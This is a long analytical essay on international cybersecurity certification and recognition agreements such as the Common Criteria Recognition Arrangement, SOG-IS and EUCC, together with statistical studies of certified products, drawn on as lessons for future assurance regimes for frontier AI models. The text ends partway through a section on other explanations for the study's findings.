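# What international cybersecurity agreements reveal about prospects for AI assurance regimes

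## Assurance, recognition and how to tell whether an agreement improved security

Under international cybersecurity agreements, governments and the technical bodies that work with them rely on one another to protect computer systems. Some governments accept each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. United Nations members share a list of voluntary norms for their own conduct online. Emergency teams in more than a hundred countries belong to an association for sharing information about attacks. The certificate arrangement dates back to 1998, so there is a long record for judging whether these agreements made computers safer.

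Governments have begun to face a similar problem with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. If a government institute tests a model in one country and people then use it in forty, the other thirty-nine governments must decide whether to rely on the test. Each could repeat it, if the developer gave access and the government had the staff, or take the result on trust. Alternatively, all forty could agree in advance on the standards a test must meet before they accept one another's results, roughly as a group of governments did for IT products.

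### The basic terms

Evaluation means testing and examining a product against stated criteria. A laboratory evaluating an electric kettle, for example, boils it dry, measures whether current leaks into the handle and compares the readings with a written safety standard. Certification is a separate body's formal statement, based on the laboratory's report, that the kettle meets the standard. Accreditation is a national body's formal confirmation, after inspecting the laboratory, that its staff are competent and impartial. It applies to the laboratory rather than to any particular kettle. Under mutual recognition, a second country's authorities accept the first country's certificate and allow the kettle to be sold without repeating the tests.

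The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish jointly, and they depend on who does the assessment. A first party supplies the product, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest. Certification in the strict sense is a third party's statement about a product. A consultant who works on the supplier's behalf and under its control counts as a first party. So a firm that tests a model for an AI developer, under the developer's control, can evaluate the model but cannot certify it in this sense. ISO/IEC also lists regulators who protect the public as examples of second parties, so it is unclear how a government AI institute would be classified.

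NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin from the US standards institute, defines assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security objectives. An assurance regime is the set of criteria, testers, certifiers and overseers that provides those grounds.

Software is harder to assure than a kettle because it changes with every update and adversaries look for whatever the tester missed. People also agree less about what "secure" means than about what makes a kettle safe. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) points out that calling a system secure presupposes criteria to measure it against. Governments spent nearly thirty years writing such criteria before they began to recognise each other's results on a common standard.

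### Three families of agreement

The first family of agreements covers the recognition of certificates. The largest is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which applies to certificates issued under the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. SOGIS is a smaller European agreement. Members agree to accept each other's certificates up to a set depth of evaluation, and those that issue certificates let the others monitor their certification bodies. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, in BSI's *International recognition of IT security certificates*, reserves the right to refuse recognition on security grounds and restricts it for test results on cryptography. A country can also rely on certificates without issuing any. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the United Kingdom stopped issuing them in 2019, citing limited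 demand and the diminishing relevance of product evaluation, but continued to recognise other members' certificates.

The second family consists of voluntary norms for states. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States (listed in Savage, *2015 GGE Norms*), agreed on eleven of them. In their United Nations report, the experts offered the norms as recommendations "for consideration by States" to reduce risks to international peace, security and stability. The General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on member states to be guided by it, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). A government that accepts the norms agrees to restrain itself and to help others in certain ways, but it takes on no new legal duty and submits no product or agency for inspection.

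The third family is cooperation between computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which handle security incidents for a country, a sector or an organisation. Their main worldwide association is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which has more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Its members include teams from Google and Airbus as well as national teams, so it is not strictly an agreement between governments. Under FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*, an applicant needs two sponsors, one of whom visits the team's premises, and every existing member receives the application. The visit is mainly meant to protect the confidentiality of what members tell each other. FIRST warns in its guide for visiting sponsors that a visit does not by itself make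 the newcomer trusted. Members have to earn each other's trust afterwards, presumably by handling incidents well.

### From the Ware Report to the Common Criteria

In October 1967 the Pentagon's research agency organised a task force, chaired by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, on how to protect classified files in computers that many people used at once. Operators had traditionally isolated computers that held classified files, but this stopped working once users sat at distant terminals. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, reported that no existing technology could secure an "open" system, one that people without a security clearance could also use.

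The task force nevertheless wanted every system certified before it handled secrets, and it distinguished three types of certification. Design certification would establish that the safeguards in a given model of machine worked. Installation certification would cover the machine in its actual location, with its actual staff, procedures and communication lines. Recertification would follow at intervals, and again after faults or modifications. For design certification, the task force recommended a team separate from both the machine's designers and the agency that would use it. It also admitted that certification was "not a fully developed technique".

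For most of the 1970s the Pentagon paid research contractors to build secure systems. Towards the end of the decade, as Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, a defence official named Steve Walker drove a change of strategy. The government would write criteria, commercial vendors would build products to meet them, and government evaluators would judge the results. The criteria came out in August 1983 and soon became known as the Orange Book. Lipner reviewed drafts of them and later worked for vendors, so his history is partly a participant's account.

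The edition of the Orange Book that the Department of Defense (1985) made mandatory for its own evaluations ranked systems in four divisions, from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection), with numbered classes within the upper three. Each class combined requirements for security features, such as controls on who may read a file, with requirements for assurance, meaning evidence that those features were present and worked. Passing an evaluation gave a product neither "certification" nor "accreditation" in the older senses the department used, where the first meant assessing a whole system for a specific mission and the second meant an official's approval to operate it.

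The American evaluation centre accepted only American vendors, and other countries built their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged their national criteria into the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC) and issued version 1.2 for a provisional period of two years. Canada published a third set of criteria in early 1993, and the United States drafted a possible successor to its own. A vendor who wanted government customers on both sides of the Atlantic could now face two evaluations of the same product.

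In June 1993 the seven organisations responsible for the North American and European criteria pooled their work. According to NIST, a first version of the Common Criteria appeared in January 1996, and version 2.0 followed in April 1998 after trial evaluations and public review. On 5 October 1998 six of the seven signed a mutual recognition arrangement, the forerunner of today's CCRA. NIST's catalogue lists the DoD Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the manuals that included the Orange Book, as withdrawn on 1 January 2000. By then vendors and customers had largely abandoned the security model behind it.

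The Orange Book had bundled security functions with assurance requirements. The new standard lists them in separate catalogues, and NIST and its partners packaged the assurance requirements into seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). An EAL indicates how deeply evaluators examined a product, not how secure the product is, since a vendor can have a narrow set of claims examined very deeply. To make claims comparable, a group of users or manufacturers can write a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one class of product.

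The evaluators changed too. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, point out that the US National Security Agency did the Orange Book evaluations itself, whereas under the Common Criteria the vendor selects and pays a commercial laboratory to do the work. A government body still licenses the laboratory and issues the certificate. Murdoch and his co-authors also note that both schemes amount to design certification in Ware's sense, which doesn't show a buyer whether the product is safe as installed.

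### Three levels of security gain

"Did the agreement improve security?" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The lowest level is activity, such as certificates issued, members admitted and meetings held, which is easy to find figures for. The CCRA reached 36 participants in August 2025, and 18 schemes issued certificates as of March 2023, according to the Common Criteria notices. But activity can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. Lipner's table of Orange Book evaluations shows five completed in 1993, seventeen in 1994, eleven in 1995 and four in 1996. Under a 1987 policy, agencies that handled national security information were to use systems of class C2, a fairly modest grade, and some of the evaluations covered successive versions of the same product. The figures mostly show that vendors respond to purchasing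 rules.

The next level up is intermediate effects, such as evaluators finding flaws, or vendors fixing them, sooner than they otherwise would have. An early case shows that a vendor may not fix a flaw that an evaluation exposes. In 1984 IBM's access-control product RACF, listed in an early draft as a candidate for class C2, received the lower class C1 in its evaluation. The surviving documents do not explain why, but Lipner remembers that discussion at the time centred on a missing safeguard against leftover data from deleted files appearing in new ones. A competing product had this safeguard. IBM's engineers thought it would slow the system too much, and the company left the gap open, at least at that point.

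The top level is outcome, meaning less harm, such as fewer successful intrusions, less stolen data and shorter outages. Gains at one level may not produce gains at the next. A vendor may fix a flaw that no attacker would have used, or attackers may move on to the next weakest part. Lipner writes that by the late 1990s, independent vulnerability finders had made it evident that evaluated products "fared no better under attack" than others. His view deserves weight because he spent decades as an insider, but he supports it with a single conference presentation from 2008 and gives no rates for evaluated and other products.

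### The missing counterfactual

Even with good figures on harm, nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. Lipner has this problem when he looks for the Orange Book's successes. Most major vendors sought C2 evaluations, and the features that class C2 required are common today, but he calls it "an open question" whether the vendors would have added them anyway.

Comparing members with non-members does not settle the matter, because membership is a choice. Economists and statisticians call this a selection effect, and for certified products it can be written out as a sum:

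observed difference = effect of certification + difference that would have existed anyway

A hypothetical example shows how much the estimated effect of certification depends on the second term. Suppose certified products average four serious flaws a year and uncertified ones six. If the vendors who seek certificates are careful firms whose products would have averaged 4.5 flaws anyway, certification removed half a flaw and selection explains the rest of the gap. The same published averages could also arise if certified products go to governments and researchers therefore search them harder. If researchers would have found eight flaws in those products without certification, then certification removed four.

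The other families of agreement have the same problem. States may agree to norms they already intended to follow. A country that can afford a good computer emergency response team can probably afford better defences generally, so it will look safer than its neighbours whether or not the team talks to anyone abroad.

Some kinds of evidence are better than others at showing whether an agreement improved security. Founding texts and membership lists show what governments intended and how many joined, but they don't compare security with and without the agreement. A statistical study can match certified products with uncertified ones of the same type, age and popularity, but it can't account for unrecorded differences, such as how careful the programmers were. Following the same product before and after certification controls for stable differences between vendors, but improvements in hacking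 tools over the same years can be mistaken for an effect of the certificate.

Rule changes are more useful, provided that they push some vendors into certification and leave comparable ones alone. With the 1987 policy on class C2, for example, a researcher might have compared the change in flaws among vendors who sold to defence agencies with the change among those who did not. The cleanest method is random assignment. An emergency team that knows of ten thousand vulnerable machines can warn the owners of a random half and count how many in each half have installed the fix a month later. Because chance alone decides who is warned, a clear difference between groups that large is almost certainly due to the warning. This method works for intermediate effects such as patching, but it is hard to imagine anyone assigning states at random to a set of norms.

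Case studies are useful, but they show less than their writers sometimes claim. One certified product with a basic security flaw is enough to disprove the claim that the certificate rules out such flaws, and a careful investigation can trace how the evaluators missed it. But a single case can't show how often evaluators miss such flaws.

### Trade gains

Many of the benefits that officials have claimed for recognition are trade gains rather than security gains. NIST said the 1998 arrangement was meant to let customers in different countries buy a product without a second evaluation and certification, and expected it to create a "level playing field" for multinational manufacturers. BSI likewise presents recognition as a way to avoid certifying one product several times. These gains are worth having, since evaluations are slow and expensive. But a vendor that needs one evaluation instead of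 ten would save just as much if the evaluation found nothing.

Cost savings and security gains can reinforce each other. NIST hoped that cheaper access to markets would make good security products more widely available, which would improve security if buyers chose them, though it did not quantify the savings or the security gain it expected. The two can also conflict. A second independent evaluation of a product is wasteful when both are sound, but it sometimes gives another laboratory a chance to catch what the first one missed. Mutual recognition removes that chance, so every country that accepts the certificate also accepts the first laboratory's mistakes.

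## What the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement commits governments to do

The terms of the CCRA, which have no legal force, show how far governments have been willing to rely on foreign laboratories. Under the current version, which 26 governments ratified in September 2014, members accept each other's certificates for fairly shallow evaluations of any product. They accept certificates for deeper evaluations only where they have written the requirements together. They may refuse a certificate when a product will handle classified information. They inspect another member's certification body only if that country agrees.

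According to the Common Criteria portal's *About The Common Criteria*, members aim to let people buy and use a certified product "without the need for further evaluation". They share four objectives: to ensure that evaluations meet high and consistent standards and contribute visibly to confidence in the products; to improve the supply of evaluated products; to end duplicate evaluations; and to make the process cheaper and more efficient. The objectives do not include reducing successful attacks, though members presumably hoped for that.

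The CCRA's central commitment is that each participant "should recognise" applicable certificates that any issuing member has authorised. The conditions and exceptions matter most, and they are easier to follow with a real product in mind.

### One firewall, from vendor to foreign buyer

The American company Fortinet makes FortiGate firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet and control which traffic may pass. In August 2023 the Dutch scheme certified version 7.0.7 of their operating system, FortiOS, according to the Common Criteria portal's *Certified Products* (2024). This kind of certification produces four documents.

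The vendor writes the security target, which identifies the exact version of the product, describes the threats it should withstand and the conditions in which people will use it, and lists the security functions that the vendor wants examined. It also states how deep the examination should go. For FortiOS 7.0.7, the level was EAL 4, plus an extra requirement on how Fortinet handles reported flaws. The evaluators have no duty to test a function that the vendor leaves out of the security target.

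A licensed laboratory then evaluates the firewall against the security target. Its staff read the design documents, repeat some of the vendor's tests, run their own and try to break in. At EAL 2 they work mainly from descriptions of the product's interfaces and overall design. At EAL 4 they also look at source code and assume a somewhat more capable attacker. They set out their findings and reasoning in an evaluation technical report, which goes to the certification body and normally stays confidential.

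The certification body reviews that report and questions the laboratory where the reasoning seems weak. It then writes a public certification report that describes what the laboratory examined and which assumptions users have to respect. If the body is satisfied, it also issues the certificate.

Suppose a government department in Australia wants to buy the firewall. The portal's entry shows a claim of EAL 4 and no protection profile, and members treat any such certificate as equivalent to EAL 2, so the department can skip a repeat evaluation at that level. If it wants assurance about the source code, it can read the Dutch work, but the Australian government hasn't agreed to accept that part. Germany applies the same rule to certificates it receives. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that the office still recognizes a certificate that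 goes beyond the limit, but counts the excess parts only up to the limit.

The certificate also covers only one version. As Zorz (2026) points out in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, it shows which version and configuration the evaluators examined, not whether the product is secure today. Fortinet obtained a separate Dutch certificate on the same day for version 6.4.9. Canada had earlier issued two for version 6.2.7, one at EAL 4 with additions in October 2021 and one against a protection profile in January 2022. Fortinet presumably wanted both Canadian certificates because its customers had different requirements. If so, it needed two certificates for one version from a single country's scheme, and recognition saved it less than intended.

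Members have since limited how long certificates stay valid. Since June 2019, the portal has moved certificates to an archive after five years unless the vendor has had the validity extended. The Dutch certificate for version 7.0.7 runs until August 2028. Five years is a long time for firewall software, and a buyer who installs later patches is strictly no longer running the version the laboratory tested. Vendors can report small changes to the certification body, and the portal then adds a maintenance report to the product's entry.

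### Who may issue certificates

The CCRA has issuing members and consuming members. An issuing member (officially a "certificate authorising participant") runs a certification body and licenses laboratories, and the other members should accept its certificates. A consuming member accepts certificates without issuing any, so a country can join without having a laboratory.

Members exclude purely commercial certification bodies, presumably because the vendor already chooses and pays the laboratory. If the certification body also earned its income from certificates, everyone in the chain would have a financial interest in a pass. A government role adds at least one party whose income doesn't depend on the vendor, though a government may still want its own industry to sell abroad. The portal lists a 2006 policy on commercial bodies and on countries with more than one body, so the question had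 evidently come up by then.

A country that wants to start issuing certificates has to pass a shadow certification, in which experts from existing members watch its certification body handle real cases. The experts can see how the body's staff read a laboratory's report, which weak points they notice, and what they do when the laboratory's argument is flawed. The existing members must then approve the country unanimously.

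Shadow certification is a better test than reading the applicant's procedures, because a certification body with an excellent quality manual can still approve a poor evaluation, and the experts would have a fair chance of seeing that happen. But the applicant knows the experts are watching and will probably put its best people on the case. Shadow certification therefore shows what a body can do when it tries hard, but not how it will treat routine cases under pressure from a vendor with a launch date.

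Requiring unanimity protects members from having to rely on a body they distrust. It also gives each member a veto, which a government could use for reasons unrelated to technical competence. The Common Criteria notices cover only acceptances, so they don't show whether or how often a member has blocked a candidate.

The notices show that moving from consuming to issuing membership can be slow. Singapore rejoined as a consuming member in June 2016 and became an issuing one in January 2019. Poland took a little over four years, from December 2018 to February 2023. Qatar joined on the same day as Singapore and began issuing in March 2023, almost seven years later. A second policy from 2006 sets time criteria for that move, but some of the wait was probably spent building a scheme and finding products to certify.

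### Checks after entry

Members assess each other's certification bodies at least every five years. The portal calls this "voluntary periodic assessment", and an assessment does need the consent of the country whose body is being assessed. The assessors look at how the body handled at least two products.

Two products is a small sample. Suppose a body mishandles one case in ten and the assessors pick two cases at random. Even if they recognise every mishandled case they look at, they will see two sound ones 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If the body mishandles half its cases, they will still see two sound ones a quarter of the time. This calculation somewhat understates what assessors can learn, because they also examine procedures and talk to staff. Still, an assessment this small is much more likely to detect a body that is failing badly than one that is somewhat careless.

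If an assessment of a certification body goes badly, the only sanction is that members stop recognising its certificates. There are no fines, and no duty to compensate buyers who relied on a bad certificate. Non-recognition is a heavy penalty for the country concerned, because vendors would take their business elsewhere, and it would embarrass an ally, so governments may hesitate to use it for anything short of a scandal. Between 2009 and 2025, the notices record countries that stopped issuing certificates or left the arrangement, but none that lost its status after an assessment. The certification bodies may all have done good work, the assessments may have been too lenient to find bad work, or members may have settled problems in private.

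The CCRA also gives buyers and vendors no legal claim. It isn't legally binding, so a vendor can't use it to force a government to accept a certificate. A certificate isn't a warranty either. If attackers get into the Australian department through the firewall, the department can't hold the Dutch certification body liable on the ground that the CCRA made the certificate valid in Australia. This is perhaps unsurprising, since few governments would certify other people's software if they had to pay for its failures. But it means that a certification body that makes an error mainly risks its reputation, and only if somebody notices the error.

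### The exception for classified uses

Members may decline to recognise a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national or international law. In particular, a government considering a product for protecting classified information may refuse to recognise its certificate, but only for that use.

The exception is older than the CCRA. SOG-IS (1999), the European agreement of the time, likewise did not oblige governments to recognise a certificate for such an application. These governments were close neighbours, and several had written a common set of criteria together, but each still decided for itself whether to rely on a certificate to protect its own secrets.

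Security evaluation began as a way to protect classified files, and this is the one use for which governments would not promise to accept each other's results. In practice, a government may well still accept a foreign certificate for this use, perhaps with extra tests of its own.

### Why members lowered the cap in 2014

Before the revision, members recognised certificates up to EAL 4, according to atsec (2012), a company with its own evaluation laboratories. Under the 2014 text, members recognise any product's certificate up to EAL 2. They recognise certificates up to EAL 4 if the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, which governments, vendors and laboratories have written together. Both kinds of certificate can include the extra requirement on handling reported flaws. Members continued to recognise re-certifications under the old rules during a 36-month transition that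 ended in September 2017.

Members officially wanted to raise the general security of certified products without raising costs or delaying their release. They also wanted results that were "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective", a phrase repeated in the announcement. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) had set the direction two years earlier. All the nations on the committee supported collaborative profiles, but two objected to the EAL 2 limit for everything else, and the committee planned further workshops to persuade them.

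Gerald Krummeck, who headed atsec's German laboratory, read the plan as an admission of failure. In *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (atsec, 2012), he wrote that the committee had failed to establish a common and sufficiently high standard, and that some nations had apparently concluded they could not trust others' certificates up to the old levels. A year later, his colleagues blamed the trouble on the arrangement's management, which they said had never specified what technical competence schemes and laboratories needed and had no detailed procedures for overseeing them (atsec, 2013). atsec sells evaluations, so it had something to lose if foreign governments stopped recognizing the deeper ones, but its staff also knew the system from the inside.

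A reader replied to Krummeck that he had left out the actual reason for the change, which was time, effort and cost. Evaluations took so long that laboratories finished them after the vendor had stopped selling the product. Cisco's *CC Embrace Reform Extend*, a vendor's view of the debate, lists both kinds of complaint: small changes to a product could lead to expensive re-certification, and results were often inconsistent between laboratories.

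Cost and distrust may both help explain why the new rule took the form it did, but I would not give them equal weight.

Members seem to have doubted that laboratories in different countries would do comparable work when left to their own judgement, and EAL 4 leaves more to judgement than EAL 2 does. This would explain why members went on accepting EAL 4 where a collaborative profile exists, since such a profile gives laboratories a shared description of the tests, so they do much the same work. Cost alone fits the lower cap reasonably well, because vendors have less reason to pay for deeper evaluation that foreign buyers don't credit, but it does not explain this exception.

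Krummeck thought this solution would not work. He argued that products in the same category differ too much for any checklist to capture what an evaluator should look for, and that an evaluation reduced to a checklist has no value. He compared evaluators to doctors, who may use a questionnaire but should not diagnose only the diseases printed on it. He preferred qualified laboratories that write down their reasoning so that others can follow and challenge it. A commenter called Dan suggested a compromise, in which laboratories document their test plans well enough for another laboratory to repeat them and get the same result. Krummeck agreed.

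Writing shared requirements has also been slow. In August 2013 atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the portal, none of them collaborative. The first collaborative profiles, for disk encryption, network devices and firewalls, appeared in February 2015. A government working group finished outlining the essential requirements for a later profile, on dedicated security components, in April 2016, and the technical community published version 1.0 in September 2020. The outline for a database systems profile went out for comment in October 2016, and the profile followed in June 2020.

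A collaborative profile also does not necessarily reach the depth that the rule permits, which is up to EAL 4. In 2020 Sweden certified an F5 firewall at EAL 1 with one addition, and the product's listed name includes the abbreviation for the firewall profile. This is only one entry, and the profile's specific tests may find problems that a generic EAL 1 evaluation would miss. Still, governments and vendors who have to agree on every requirement may settle well below the maximum.

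### Deeper recognition inside Europe

European governments have a further-reaching agreement among themselves, SOG-IS (2010), named after the Senior Officials Group for Information Systems Security. Its members recognise certificates up to EAL 4 for products in general, and at higher levels in specified technical domains, chiefly smart cards and similar devices. A German ministry buying the Dutch-certified firewall in 2023 could therefore rely on the full EAL 4, while the Australian department could rely only on EAL 2.

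The gap is wider for chips. In May 2024 France certified a family of Samsung smart-card chips at EAL 6 with an addition. Under the CCRA rule, a member outside the European agreement treats that certificate as EAL 2. The recognised level therefore depends on which government is relying on the certificate as well as on the quality of the evaluation. Europe's smart-card evaluators are a fairly small group with specialised equipment and shared knowledge of attacks, which probably makes it easier for governments to judge one another's laboratories.

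The European Union has since turned this practice into law. *EUCC Certification Scheme*, a page from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes EUCC as a voluntary scheme that builds on the SOG-IS framework. Vendors can choose whether to seek a certificate, but the scheme's rules are binding. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/482, certification bodies issue certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on how hard the evaluators try to break the product. The Common Criteria grade this testing from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 count as substantial, and grades 3 to 5 as high. An ordinary EAL 2 evaluation includes grade 2, so the boundary between the EU's two levels is at about the point where general recognition under the CCRA stops.

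EUCC differs from the CCRA in how it controls certifiers. Private certification bodies can take part if they are accredited, but any body, public or private, needs further authorisation to issue certificates at the high level. Bodies that issue at that level undergo peer assessment every five years, the same interval as in the CCRA, but under EUCC the assessment is a legal duty. Vendors must also monitor certified products for vulnerabilities and deal with any they find, which partly addresses the problem of certificates that describe an earlier version of the product. A 2025 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, distinguishes minor changes to a product, which the vendor can handle through maintenance, from major ones.

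ENISA announced the scheme's first certificates, from France, in April 2025 and reported the first at the substantial level that July. The scheme has been replacing those of individual EU countries, and according to the consultancy CCLab, vendors had until February 2026 to finish certifications already under way under the national schemes. It is too early to tell whether binding rules produce better evaluations than the voluntary arrangement did.

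### Labels for consumer devices

For cheaper products, Singapore has signed recognition agreements with one country at a time instead of trying to bring dozens of governments into one arrangement. Its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme labels devices such as home assistants, alarm systems and internet gateways, with several levels that show how much security the maker has demonstrated. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024) records the agreements with those two countries. Finland and the United Kingdom are also partners, and Japan became the fifth, with effect from 1 June 2026, according to the agency's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026).

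Such agreements can be asymmetrical. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* sets out terms that took effect on 1 January 2026. Britain treats a device with the Singapore label as meeting the requirements of its own product security law, but the maker of a device that complies with the British law gets only a simplified application for Singapore's lowest label, Level 1. This seems a sensible way to handle two schemes of different depth, because each side credits the other's work for what it covers.

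These agreements are easier to make than the CCRA was because the requirements are simpler and the products are cheap devices, such as smart doorbells, that aren't meant to protect state secrets. They mainly save manufacturers repeated tests and paperwork, and they are too recent for anyone to know much about their effect on security.

Eleven members launched a wider group, the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative, in October 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025). The European Commission joined in November 2026, and its *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) names Australia, Brunei, Canada, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom as the other members. They want to raise basic security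 and cut the cost of compliance while respecting each member's own legal framework. The Commission's summary says the members intend to set up a multilateral cooperation forum, although Singapore had described the initiative itself as such a forum a year earlier. These shared aims fall well short of a promise to accept one another's labels.

### Members and absentees

In January 2026, the Common Criteria portal listed 36 CCRA members. Eighteen issue certificates: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. The other 18 only accept them. Eleven of these are European: Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Slovakia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The remaining seven are Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan,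 New Zealand and Pakistan.

At the end of January 2019, the arrangement had 30 members, 18 of which issued certificates. Since then, Poland and Qatar have started issuing them, Britain and New Zealand have stopped, and six countries have joined as consumers, which rely on other members' evaluations. More governments now depend on the same number of certification bodies, so a mistake by any one body affects more governments.

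The countries that pulled back mostly cited effort and resources, and only Britain also questioned the value of product evaluation itself. New Zealand, which had shared a certification authority with Australia, gave up its issuing status from October 2021, saying that this better reflected how much work it was putting in. Singapore left the CCRA altogether in June 2015 because it could not staff and fund the programme at a level it considered satisfactory. Representatives of the CCRA's three committees tried to find an alternative and failed, but Singapore rejoined within about a year.

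China, Russia and Brazil are not members. One possible obstacle for China and Russia is that any member, including the United States, could withhold the unanimous consent they would need to issue certificates. They also might not want to let foreign experts watch their certification bodies at work, or to accept American certificates for products in their own government offices. A country can use the Common Criteria without joining, because the standard is public. In September 2010 the management committee acknowledged that some unnamed non-members had set up their own Common Criteria schemes. It said that members shared information about these schemes, that each government could respond as it saw fit, and that the CCRA remained open to new applications.

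## Statistical studies of certified products

The main finding of a study of more than 5,000 Common Criteria certificates is that products that went through more demanding evaluations tend to have somewhat less severe known flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The study included no uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification itself makes a product safer. Smaller studies and government reviews don't answer that question either, partly because nondisclosure agreements hide most of what evaluators find.

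### Matching certificates with known flaws

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the public records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and searched for each product in the National Vulnerability Database. The US standards institute maintains this database, which lists the products and versions that each CVE affects. CVEs are entries in a public catalogue of known software and hardware vulnerabilities.

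The certificates and the database share no common product number, so the researchers wrote a program that matches them by name. It requires the same vendor and matching main version numbers, so a flaw listed for version 5.1 can count against a certified version 5.1.2. It then checks whether the certificate's title is similar enough to the product's name in the database. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

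The program found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 5% and 7%. These shares likely understate the true rates, because the program found a matching product name for only 684 certificates, about 13% of the total, and counted the rest as having no known vulnerabilities. Slightly more than half of the 684 had a known vulnerability, but that share is probably too high, since a product is more likely to have an entry in the database if somebody has reported a flaw in it.

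The researchers describe their counts as a lower bound because many vulnerabilities never receive a CVE. This is mostly fair, but the method also raises the counts, because about one match in nine is wrong and the program includes flaws in parts of the product that the vendor left out of the evaluation.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. Some of these are presumably flaws that the evaluators missed, but the percentage is a poor measure of how good the evaluators were. The flaws a laboratory missed would become public later whether it had caught 90% of all flaws or none, and nobody has counted the flaws that laboratories caught.

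The other 41% were already public on the certification date, even though evaluators are supposed to search public records for known flaws. The vendor may have patched the certified version or excluded the affected feature, or the match between flaw and product may be wrong. A flaw can also become public between the laboratory's last search and certification. The US scheme did not require its officials to search again before issuing a certificate, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025).

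The most common flaws in certified products were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, followed by poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information. The eight most common weaknesses that an earlier study found in open-source projects were all among the top fifteen for certified products. This comparison covers types of flaw but not their rates, so certified products could have a tenth as many buffer overflows as open-source projects even if buffer overflows topped both lists.

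### How the correlations work

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether stricter evaluation is associated with better security. They ranked products by how strict their evaluation was, for instance by EAL, and again by the number of vulnerabilities that became public while their certificates were valid. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If stricter evaluation reduces vulnerabilities, the coefficient should be negative.

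They repeated the calculation with the average severity of each product's vulnerabilities, on a standard scale up to 10. They also replaced the EAL with nine of the separate assurance requirements that evaluators grade, such as how hard the evaluators try to break the product. An asterisk in the table marks a result that was significant at the 1% level.

| Measure of strictness | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
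|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28* |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07* | −0.35* |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08* | −0.35* |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08* | −0.34* |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33* |
| Independent testing | −0.05* | −0.29* |
| Functional specification | −0.06* | −0.24* |
| Security objectives | −0.07* | −0.14 |
| Security requirements | −0.07* | −0.12 |
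| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A product's EAL is practically no help in predicting how many vulnerabilities people will report in it. Even if there were no link, chance would produce a coefficient of −0.02 or lower about one time in six. Seven of the nine separate requirements had a statistically significant link to the number of vulnerabilities, but only because the samples were large, since a coefficient of −0.08 is close to zero.

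The link with severity is larger, and chance alone would very rarely produce it. But a significance test shows only that a link probably exists, not how large it is. Squaring the correlation of −0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in EAL account for roughly 8% of the variation in the severity ranking. For the strongest requirements, the share is about 12%.

If two products have known vulnerabilities and different EALs, a correlation of −0.28 means that the one with the higher EAL would have the milder flaws about 59% of the time, assuming reasonably regular data. A correlation of −0.35 would raise this to about 62%, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers call these relationships strong, but "modest" would be a fairer word.

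The severity results also rest on fewer products than the study's size suggests. A product without known vulnerabilities has no average severity, so most of the certificates drop out. The coefficients and p-values imply a sample of around 180 products. Some of these are probably versions of one another, as with the FortiGate firewall software. Versions that share most of their code aren't independent evidence, so the uncertainty is larger than the p-values indicate.

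The table also cannot show which requirement matters most, because a vendor who chooses a higher EAL usually faces stricter requirements for testing, documentation and record-keeping all at once. This may be why tracking a product's parts correlates with severity about as well as trying to break into the product does.

### Other explanations for the link with severity

The study's most serious limitation is that it included no uncertified products. Its correlations compare stricter certification with laxer certification, so they don't show whether certification at the lowest level removes most serious flaws or none.

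Vendors also choose the level at which each product is evaluated. A small device with one function is cheaper to examine deeply than an operating system with millions of lines of code, and it probably offers attackers fewer ways to do serious damage. If simple devices tend to get higher EALs, that alone could produce the whole correlation, even if the evaluations had no effect. The published coefficients don't adjust for type of product, vendor or popularity.

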